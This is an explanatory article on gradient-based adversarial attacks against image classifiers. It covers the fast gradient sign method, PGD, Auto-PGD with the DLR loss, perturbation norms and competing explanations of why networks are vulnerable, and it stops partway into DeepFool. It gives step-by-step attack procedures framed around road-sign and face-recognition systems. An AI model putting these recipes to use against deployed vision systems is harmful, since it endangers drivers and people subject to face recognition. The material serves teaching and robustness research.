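# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers, and the threat they pose to self-driving and face recognition

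## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and the white-box attacker

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "stop sign" or a person's name. Most are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled pictures sets the constants used in those steps, called weights. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose to make a model get it wrong, usually while a person can still see the original content. The difference between the changed picture and the original is called the perturbation, written δ.

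Camera-based driving systems use such networks to read road signs, and face recognition systems use similar ones to tell people apart. An attacker who has a copy of the weights can use calculus to find how each pixel affects the output, and so work out which small change does the most damage instead of guessing.

### From pixels to a label

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, usually stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers divide these numbers by 255, so that 0 means off and 1 means full brightness, and join them into one vector x with d entries. Every image of a given size is then a point in [0,1]^d.

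Much of the research uses two public collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck, and its pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, so d = 3,072. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and larger photographs, which researchers resize to fit the network. At 299 by 299 pixels, d = 268,203. The early papers also rely on MNIST, an easier collection of greyscale handwritten digits with d = 784.

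For each class k the network computes a raw score from x, the logit z_k(x). The label f(x) is the class with the largest logit. Write y for the true class. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit:

m(x) = z_y(x) − max z_k(x), taken over all classes k ≠ y

The classifier gets the picture wrong when the margin is negative. Suppose a classifier with only three classes gives a picture of a frog logits of 3 for frog, 2 for ship and 0 for truck. The margin is 1, the gap between the frog and ship logits. An attacker has to make it negative, and can do this by lowering the frog logit, raising the ship logit, or both.

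Training uses a smoother measure of error, the loss L(x, y). The usual method first converts logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the true class's probability. In the example, the true class, frog, has a probability of about 0.71, and the loss is 0.35. The loss approaches 0 as that probability approaches 1, and grows without limit as it approaches 0.

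### Two gradients from one network

A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each number that can vary. During training, the picture stays fixed and the weights vary. For each picture, the training program computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, then nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the entries of x. These derivatives form the input gradient, which has 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 picture. If the entry for some pixel's red value is 5, then raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.05. Backpropagation computes both this gradient and the one used in training, so software that can train a network has nearly everything needed to attack one. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow,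 Shlens and Szegedy (2014), uses only one input gradient.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Researchers pose the attacker's problem in two forms. One asks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d

The other fixes a budget ε, the largest perturbation the attack may use, and asks for as much damage as possible within it:

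maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d

The symbol ‖δ‖ denotes a measure of the perturbation's size. Some attacks lower the margin instead of raising the loss, which serves the same purpose.

The condition x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d keeps the result a valid picture. A pixel value of 0.98 can rise by at most 0.02, so an attack that pushes it further has to clip it back to 1. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker can also tighten the limits on chosen pixels until they cannot change, and so alter an object without altering its background.

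In practice, neither problem can be solved exactly for a large network. The loss has many peaks and valleys, and a search that follows the gradient can stop at a poor one. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, because the attack may just have been weak.

Biggio and Roli argue that the smallest perturbation that flips the label is a good measure of a model's sensitivity but a poor test of its security. A real attacker has no reason to stop as soon as the label flips, and would rather use the whole perturbation budget to make the model confidently wrong. Biggio and Roli recommend running the attack at a range of budgets and plotting how accuracy falls as the budget grows.

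### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines white-box attacks more narrowly in its taxonomy, requiring that the attacker also know the training data, and uses "gray-box" for everything between white-box and black-box. A gradient attack doesn't need the training data, because the architecture and weights are enough to compute the gradient.

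Researchers assume a white-box attacker, one who has the model's weights, mainly because that is the worst case. Few people outside a carmaker will ever have the weights of its vision system, but Carlini and Wagner (2016) also call the assumption realistic in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They argue that an attacker without the weights can train a surrogate model, attack that, and count on transfer, which is when an adversarial example made for one model also fools another.

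Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label t. In a targeted attack, the condition f(x + δ) ≠ y becomes f(x + δ) = t, and the attacker lowers the loss for t instead of raising it for y. Some targets are much easier to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

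Papers on these attacks often report two scores. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal, so a rate of 60% means something different for a targeted attack than for an untargeted one. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly after an attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The test images include those the model got wrong before the attack, so robust accuracy is not just 100% minus the success rate.

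*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports typical results for ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, trained on CIFAR-10 with no defence. The model correctly labels 91.67% of unaltered test pictures. When a standard set of four attacks may change each pixel value by up to 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, robust accuracy is 39.15%. It falls to 6.46% at 2/255 and to zero at 8/255. The best-known countermeasure is adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated during training.

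### Four ways to measure a change

A norm reduces the d separate changes in δ to one number. For example, a picture with four values could have the perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0).

- L0 is the number of changed entries: 2.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- L2 is the Euclidean length: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- L∞ is the largest single change: 0.4.

L1 and L2 are the p-norm, (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), with p = 1 and p = 2. L∞ is its limit as p grows. L0 is not a true norm, because its value stays the same when every change is doubled. It also takes only whole-number values, so it has no useful gradient, and attacks that minimise it need special methods.

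The choice of norm decides which perturbations count as small. Compare two changes to a CIFAR-10 picture:

| Change | L0 (values) | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

The two changes are almost the same size in L2. The single-pixel change is about 32 times larger in L∞ and about a thousand times smaller in L0.

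Papers measure L0 in different units, so the white pixel in the table could equally well score 1. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs, so an attack on CIFAR-10 can score at most 1,024. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) lets the attack alter each colour value separately and counts the changed values, out of 3,072. A score of 30 changed pixels may mean anything from 30 to 90 changed values, so L0 results in different units are not directly comparable, and no fixed factor converts one into the other.

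### What people notice

Papers often call adversarial perturbations imperceptible, a word that suits small L∞ and L2 changes better than small L0 changes. A low L∞ budget caps the change to each entry, and so does a low L2 budget, since no entry can exceed the length of the whole vector. An L0 budget doesn't limit the size of each change, so an attack may turn a dark pixel white, which shows up as a speck on a plain background. Biggio and Roli say that dense attacks look like a slight blur and sparse ones like salt-and-pepper noise.

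Even for L∞, "imperceptible" is a doubtful description of changes at 8/255, the budget that most CIFAR-10 studies use. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* includes a survey in which 330 people judged photographs of birds one at a time. They did poorly at 1/255 but spotted the altered pictures over 80% of the time at 8/255. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that people shown pairs of face photographs performed at chance level at 4/255 and were correct 60.8% of the time at 8/255. The pictures, attacks and tasks all differed, so the two results don't really conflict. Both groups were also looking for a change, which a passer-by would not be. Some recent papers have dropped the claim, including *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which describes its 8/255 changes as small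 but "not strictly imperceptible".

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that a better choice of norm would not fix this. Participants increased the strength of a perturbation step by step and stopped when the picture first looked different. The study kept data from the 42 who passed attention checks. If human vision followed some p-norm, the just-noticeable change to a given picture would have the same norm whatever its pattern. In one test, the perturbation changed 288 red values in a photograph of a cat. The median participant noticed at a change of 62 levels out of 255 when the values were scattered at random, but at 37 when they lay around the cat's eyes. At each strength, both patterns change the same number of values by the same amount, so they are the same size under every p-norm, and no choice of p can account for the gap.

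Of the measures Sen and colleagues tried, p = 3 came closest to the human judgements, though hardly any attack uses it. Norms can also be large when people see almost no change. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a slight rotation of a photograph is almost invisible to people but produces a large distance in pixel values. Researchers still use norms because they are simple to compute and easy to compare. It is safest to treat a budget as an agreed limit on the attack, not as a measure of what people can see.

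### The discovery

People were fooling classifiers well before deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace this work back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word. Many hoped nonlinear models would be harder to fool. As late as 2013, one team reported that its most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, but that strategy suited linear models and was too crude for nonlinear ones.

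In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues altered inputs by following the gradient of the classifier's score, while staying within a maximum distance of the starting point. This is the budget form of the problem. They altered a handwritten "3" under an L1 limit until a linear classifier read it as a "7", although it looked little like one. They also attacked detectors that classified PDFs as malicious or harmless by their keyword counts. An attacker can add keywords to a file but can't easily remove any. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade linear detectors. Neural networks seemed tougher at first, because their gradient was close to zero over wide regions and the search stalled. Adding a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones restarted the search.

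Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, independently reached much the same result while studying what deep networks learn, rather than security. They looked for the smallest change to a picture, measured by L2 distance, that would make a network give it a chosen label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected the object or its background to change visibly, but the changes were barely visible. AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples", and found that some of theirs also fooled separately trained networks.

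For a small network trained on MNIST, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square, on the 0-to-1 scale) produced an error on every picture, while random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, produced none. The errors therefore depended on the direction of the change and could not be explained by its size alone.

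## Why a small step along the gradient changes the label

An attacker can easily find a harmful direction by computing the input gradient. Researchers still disagree about why well-trained networks have such directions.

### The best step under each norm

Write g for the input gradient of the loss at the picture x. For a small enough perturbation,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ

where g·δ is the dot product: multiply each entry of g by the matching entry of δ and add up the results. This first-order approximation treats the loss around x as a plain slope. Its error grows with the curvature of the loss and roughly with the square of the perturbation's length. Since L(x, y) doesn't depend on δ, the attacker only has to make g·δ as large as the budget allows, and that simpler problem has an exact solution.

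Under an L∞ budget, each entry may move by up to ε whatever the others do. So every entry should move the full distance, up where its derivative is positive and down where it is negative:

δ = ε sign(g)

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. An entry with a tiny derivative moves as far as one with a huge derivative, because moving it less would not let any other entry move further. If the step takes a value outside the pixel range, the attacker clips it, and the clipped step is still the best one available.

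Under an L2 budget the entries compete, since moving one uses up length that another could have used. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, and it reaches that limit only when they point the same way. The best step is therefore the gradient, rescaled to length ε:

δ = ε g / ‖g‖₂

Clipping this step leaves some of the budget unused. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, describe an exact solution that respects the pixel range. For L2, each entry moves in proportion to its derivative until it reaches black or white, and the rest of the budget goes to the remaining entries. The method works for any p above 1, with entry i moving in proportion to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)) unless it reaches black or white. As p grows, the exponent approaches 0 and all entries move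 almost equally far, as in the sign step. As p falls towards 1, the entry with the largest derivative takes nearly the whole budget.

Under an L0 budget, only the pixel range limits how far each chosen entry can move. An entry with a positive derivative can rise to 1, for a predicted gain of gᵢ(1 − xᵢ), and one with a negative derivative can fall to 0, for a predicted gain of |gᵢ|xᵢ. The attacker computes this gain for every entry and changes the k entries where it is largest. These may not be the entries with the largest derivatives. A value of 0.9 with a derivative of 20 can gain only 2, while a value of 0.2 with a derivative of 5 can gain 4. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) applies the same rule to whole pixels by adding the gains of the three colour values. However, jumps this large often make the first-order approximation inaccurate, so L0 attacks need their own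 search methods.

### A linear example

Take a classifier with one score, s = w·x, that labels a picture "frog" when s is positive and "ship" when it is negative. It has 3,072 inputs, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The gradient of the score with respect to x is w everywhere, so the first-order approximation is exact.

Suppose a picture of a frog scores 0.5, and the attacker has an L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. Moving one input by that much shifts the score by about 0.0003. But if each of the 3,072 inputs moves that much in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 0.96, to −0.46, and the label changes from frog to ship.

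If each input changes by the same amount but with a random sign, the contributions mostly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of about 0.017. Flipping this label would take a fluctuation of nearly 29 standard deviations. The aligned step changes the total by √3,072, or about 55, times as much as a typical random step of the same size, which is why the small perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues worked where larger random noise failed.

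Under L0, an input that moves across the full range shifts the score by 0.01, so about 96 inputs would have to move that far to match the dense step. If they all started at mid-grey, they could move only half as far, and it would take about 193. Equal weights are the worst case for a sparse attack, though. If ten of the weights had size 0.1, moving just those ten inputs across the full range would match the dense step.

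Goodfellow and colleagues state the general rule that the aligned step moves the score by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. As n increases, the L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε but its effect on the score grows, provided the weights don't shrink as fast as n grows.

### The fast gradient sign method

The L∞ step, applied once to a neural network, is the fast gradient sign method:

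x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the input gradient, called g above. This single step was much faster than the search that Szegedy and colleagues had used.

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a classifier with a single linear layer to 99.9%. A maxout network, a strong deep model of the time, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A quarter of the pixel range is a large change, but they argued that it was justified because MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, and people can read the altered digits without difficulty. Training on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helped, as two networks trained this way still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial digits.

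For ImageNet they showed a single photograph, which GoogLeNet, then a leading network, mislabelled at ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A later survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), gives error rates of 63–69% for budgets between 2 and 32 levels out of 255. A sixteenfold increase in the budget therefore changed the error rate by only about six percentage points. In a linear model the effect would have grown in proportion to the step, so the network's loss must curve away from the slope the attacker measured at the start. Much stronger attacks, which take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one, have since replaced this method.

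### Are networks too linear?

The attacks work whichever explanation is right. The explanations still matter because they lead to different predictions about which models are vulnerable and when an adversarial example will transfer to another model.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the near-linearity of deep networks. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train, and for small changes to the image, the resulting network behaves much like the frog-and-ship classifier. Earlier researchers had speculated that the cause was extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with overfitting.

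If linearity causes this vulnerability, simple linear models should be vulnerable too, and they are. A linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s went from a 1.6% error rate to 99% under the sign step, which is exactly optimal against a linear model. Adversarial examples should also fill broad regions rather than small pockets. When Goodfellow and colleagues increased ε along one fixed direction, the logits changed almost linearly and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε.

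A less linear model should resist these attacks. A radial basis function network, whose confidence fades with distance from a stored pattern, still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Networks of this kind generalise poorly, and attempts to train deeper versions failed.

The linear account also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between models. On this account, networks trained on the same data all resemble the same linear classifier, so they should make the same mistakes. When a digit fooled both the maxout network and a single-layer classifier, the two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a radial basis function network, the figure was 54.3%. Quirks of individual networks are a poor alternative explanation, because an ensemble of twelve networks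 with different random starting points still misclassified 91.1% of the examples made to fool it.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) raises two objections to the linear account. Some adversarial examples lie where the network is clearly not linear, and less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. The plateau on ImageNet also fits badly with a purely linear account. Even where the account holds, it explains how thousands of small effects can add up, but not why training should give weight to thousands of patterns that people ignore.

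### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas and colleagues propose that the network relies on those patterns because they are informative. For two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. A feature is useful for predicting the label if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to each picture. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor a dog's ears over a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well.

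Their best-known experiment tests this by relabelling pictures. They take a training picture, say of a dog, and choose a wrong class, such as "frog". They then run a targeted attack on an ordinary network, within a small L2 budget (0.5 for CIFAR-10), until the network classifies the picture as a frog. They label the altered picture "frog", although a person still sees a dog. After doing this for the whole training set, they train a new network from scratch on the result and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

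If adversarial perturbations were meaningless noise that happened to upset one network, the new network would learn nothing of use. In fact it learned a good deal:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class shifted to the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

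Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. In the last row, the most striking one, every dog in the training set is labeled "frog", so a network that learned what people see would call the dogs in the test set frogs and score close to zero. The new network could do well only by learning from the perturbations, so they must contain real information about the classes they were aimed at.

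In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the data. They used an adversarially trained network to build new training pictures that kept only what this network responds to. Ordinary training on those pictures gave 85.4% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 48.2% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original pictures gives 4.5% robust accuracy at that budget. Much of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data and not from the training method.

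On this account, adversarial examples transfer between networks because different networks pick up the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted version of the relabelled pictures and found that the original attacks most often fooled the architectures that learned the most from those pictures.

Critics tried to refute the relabelling result, but several initially sceptical research groups that published commentaries in the journal *Distill* replicated and extended it, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). One of them, Gabriel Goh, found that traces of robust features leak into the random version of the data and account for a small part of the accuracy of models trained on it. This leakage can't support the noise theory in the shifted version, where robust features point to the wrong answer.

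The more serious limit is that some adversarial examples are just bugs, as Ilyas and colleagues accept. Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that don't transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) proposes using an ensemble of networks to tell such bugs apart from other adversarial examples. It also reports that the supposedly robust training sets still contain non-robust features, which would help explain why training on them gave only 48.2% robust accuracy, compared with 82.5% for adversarial training at the same budget.

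### Features that share neurons

Some newer explanations are based on how the network represents images internally. Each layer turns the picture into a list of numbers, one per neuron, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Researchers often assume that a property such as "has fur" corresponds to a direction in that space. (These directions are also called features, though they differ from the functions Ilyas and colleagues define.) A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more properties than that, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

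The overlap does little harm on ordinary pictures because they activate few features at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly. If 50 features each overlap the "frog" direction by 0.1, and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the activation along that direction rises by 0.5 even though the picture contains no frog. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear example, with features in place of pixels.

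*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that this may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis trained toy models to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. The models packed in more features when each feature was rarer in the data, and the more they packed in, the more vulnerable they were (a correlation of about 0.99). Adversarial training reduced the packing. In their reading of the relabelling experiment, a perturbation aimed at "frog" activates, through overlap, a mix of features the network uses to recognise frogs, and a new network can learn from that mix.

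Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so for ResNet-18 they relied on a proxy. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few learned directions at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of more robust networks more accurately. They take this as a sign that those networks have less superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) object that other differences between the networks could also explain the more accurate reconstruction, and that nobody has ruled them out.

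Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, ran the cleanest tests, on small linear networks with fewer neurons in the middle layer than classes. Gradient attacks on them matched the perturbation predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is limited evidence that the overlaps cause the vulnerability, because in a linear network the predicted perturbation is the L2 gradient step derived above, which a gradient attack should find whatever the cause. Widening the middle layer to one neuron per class gave stronger evidence. The directions became orthogonal, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. (An attempt counted only if the picture's true class, defined by a formula, stayed the same.) Transfer between separately trained networks also rose as predicted, from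 5% to 98%, as correlations in the data pushed the networks towards the same arrangement of features.

Results for image classifiers were less clear. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, a common type of image network, and measured how far each attack pushed classes that were neither its source nor its target. With two neurons for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the pattern of pushes correlated with the overlaps at 0.89. With ten neurons, the correlation fell to 0.16. If overlap in that layer were the main cause of vulnerability, the wider networks should have been much harder to fool, but Shi and colleagues note that robustness stayed low and roughly flat. Overlap in earlier layers, or something else, may be responsible. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

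On this account, adversarial training should also reduce superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that it sometimes increases superposition instead. On easy tasks with capacity to spare, networks became more robust while representing more features, though the number of features fell on hard tasks or in small networks. Their measure also depends on sparse autoencoders, so the result doesn't refute Gorton and Lewis outright, but a simple rule that less superposition means more robustness looks wrong.

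*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) tries to combine the two feature-based accounts. It suggests that adversarial training removes non-robust features because their interference with other features is the most harmful. Superposition would then be the internal mechanism behind what Ilyas and colleagues observed in models' behavior, at least in the settings where superposition falls.

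### Class regions that fill the space

Older geometric explanations held that in a space with thousands of dimensions, any classifier must have a class boundary close to most pictures. Ilyas and colleagues reply that this can't be the full explanation, because people have trained reasonably robust classifiers on the same pictures.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) avoids that objection by measuring each network separately. It estimates how many dimensions the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence extends in. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions. Real photographs of one class, measured the same way, vary in about 10. A region that extends in nearly every dimension passes close to every picture, including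 pictures of dogs.

They predicted that more robust networks would have class regions of lower dimension, and that random points would lie further from those regions. Both predictions held across 18 networks, and the dimension fell to about 250 for the most robust one. But the relation is loose. One network reached a robust accuracy of 43% even though its class regions still had between about 1,400 and 3,000 dimensions.

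The method for sampling the regions is also a problem. It starts from random noise and follows the gradient until the network is 90% confident. A fragile network reaches that confidence after a tiny change, so its samples are still almost pure noise, and noise varies in every dimension. The regions' high dimension may therefore be another effect of fragility rather than its cause.

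## Attacks that may change every pixel: PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner

The multi-step attacks that replaced the fast gradient sign method either keep the perturbation within a fixed size limit or search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The best-known ones can alter every pixel and measure the perturbation's size with the L∞ or L2 norm.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack for a fixed budget. Under an L∞ budget ε it works like this:

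1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every value in the picture, and clip the result to the pixel range.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every value by a small step α, up if its derivative is positive and down if it is negative.
4. If a value is now more than ε from where it was in the original picture, bring it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
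5. Clip every value to between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times. Then, if computing time allows, restart from a new random point, and count the attack as a success if any run fools the network.

In symbols, with Π standing for steps 4 and 5 together:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)))

With a value of 0.50, a budget of 0.03, a step of 0.01 and no random start, three upward steps take the value to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. A fourth takes it to 0.54, which is over budget, so the projection returns it to 0.53. If the derivative then turns negative, the next step takes the value back to 0.52. The single-step method can't reverse direction in this way. With a random start at 0.48, the same four upward steps would end at 0.52. Crossing the whole allowed interval, from 0.47 to 0.53, takes six steps, so a run with too few steps can't reach every picture within the budget.

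Under an L2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length α. If the perturbation then exceeds the budget, the projection scales the whole perturbation down to fit. With a budget of 0.5, for example, a perturbation of (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, becomes (0.3, 0.4). Clipping to the pixel range can only shorten the perturbation, so the result stays within budget.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied the fast gradient sign method repeatedly. Their basic iterative method, also called iterative gradient sign, starts at the original picture and clips the result after every small step. They also used a targeted version, which lowers the loss for the class with the lowest predicted probability. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the formula for this version.

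In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues added the random starts and restarts and used them to test whether the search gets trapped. For each of a handful of pictures, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at many different peaks, about as far apart as random points within the budget would be, but the loss at these peaks was nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks.

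They tested PGD on two networks that they had adversarially trained, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | MNIST robust accuracy | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
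| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

The MNIST attack used steps of 0.01, so in 40 steps a pixel value could move by at most 0.4, while the allowed interval can be 0.6 wide. That may be part of why extra steps and restarts helped. Restarts can also help even if most runs reach peaks of about the same loss, because one run may fail to get a picture near the class boundary misclassified and the next may succeed. All 100,000 runs used the same method and the same loss, so the evidence about peaks does not show what a better method would find.

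### Auto-PGD

An attacker using PGD has to choose a step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried seven fixed step sizes, from a hundredth of the budget to twice the budget, on four adversarially trained networks, with 1,000 iterations per run. The loss tended to level off too low whatever the step size, so the number of iterations is a poor measure of a PGD attack's strength.

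Their alternative, Auto-PGD, requires the user to choose only the number of iterations. It starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed interval, and halves the step when progress slows. It also adds momentum by combining 75% of the ordinary PGD step with 25% of the previous move.

Auto-PGD decides at fixed checkpoints whether to halve its step size. In a run of 100 iterations, these come at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the early stretches are long and leave time to explore. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the best image found so far and searches more finely from there.

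Croce and Hein also changed the loss. Write p_k for the probability that the network gives class k. The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ p_k∇z_k, summed over all classes k ≠ y

When the network is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_k is close to 0, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes. An L∞ attack uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so tiny entries don't weaken it unless the computer rounds them to zero, which has no sign. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and PGD achieved little. Dividing all the logits by a constant restored the gradient without changing any predicted labels, and the robust accuracy fell sharply.

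An attack can avoid this by raising the negative of the margin, a loss that comes from Carlini and Wagner. Its gradient has no probabilities in it. It still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits, though, so Croce and Hein divided the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. They call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max z_k) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), with the maximum over k ≠ y

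The frog picture from earlier had logits of 3 for frog, 2 for ship and 0 for truck, so its DLR loss is −1/3. If all three logits were a hundred times larger, 32-bit arithmetic would round the frog's probability to exactly 1, but the DLR loss would still be −1/3.

Croce and Hein compared the attacks on 43 networks built to resist L∞ attacks. Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of the networks with cross-entropy and on 35 with DLR. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the strongest fixed-step version and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Switching Auto-PGD to DLR lowered it to 48.53%. The choice of loss therefore mattered more than the step size for these networks, but it made little difference for networks built to resist L2 attacks.

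Auto-PGD also has a targeted version, which perturbs the image towards several likely wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. Croce and Hein made Auto-PGD the core of AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that is now a standard test of defences.

### Searching for the smallest change

A fixed-budget attack shows only whether it succeeded on each picture at one budget. A minimum-norm attack finds the distance from each picture to an adversarial example, and those distances can be used to estimate robust accuracy at every budget. Each distance is only an upper bound on the smallest possible one, because a better search might find a closer adversarial example.

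The condition that the label must change is a yes-or-no condition, so it has no useful gradient. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a loss for the target class t and solved

minimise c‖δ‖₂² + L(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d

They used L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates curvature from recent gradients and can keep values within limits. The constant c sets how strongly distance from the original picture is penalized. If c is too high, the picture stays near the original and keeps its label, and if it is too low, the attack succeeds with a needlessly large perturbation. The attacker therefore has to solve the problem repeatedly with different values of c.

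### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use geometry in place of this search. For a linear classifier with two classes and score s(x) = w·x + b, the boundary is the flat surface where s = 0. The shortest way to it is perpendicular, along w:

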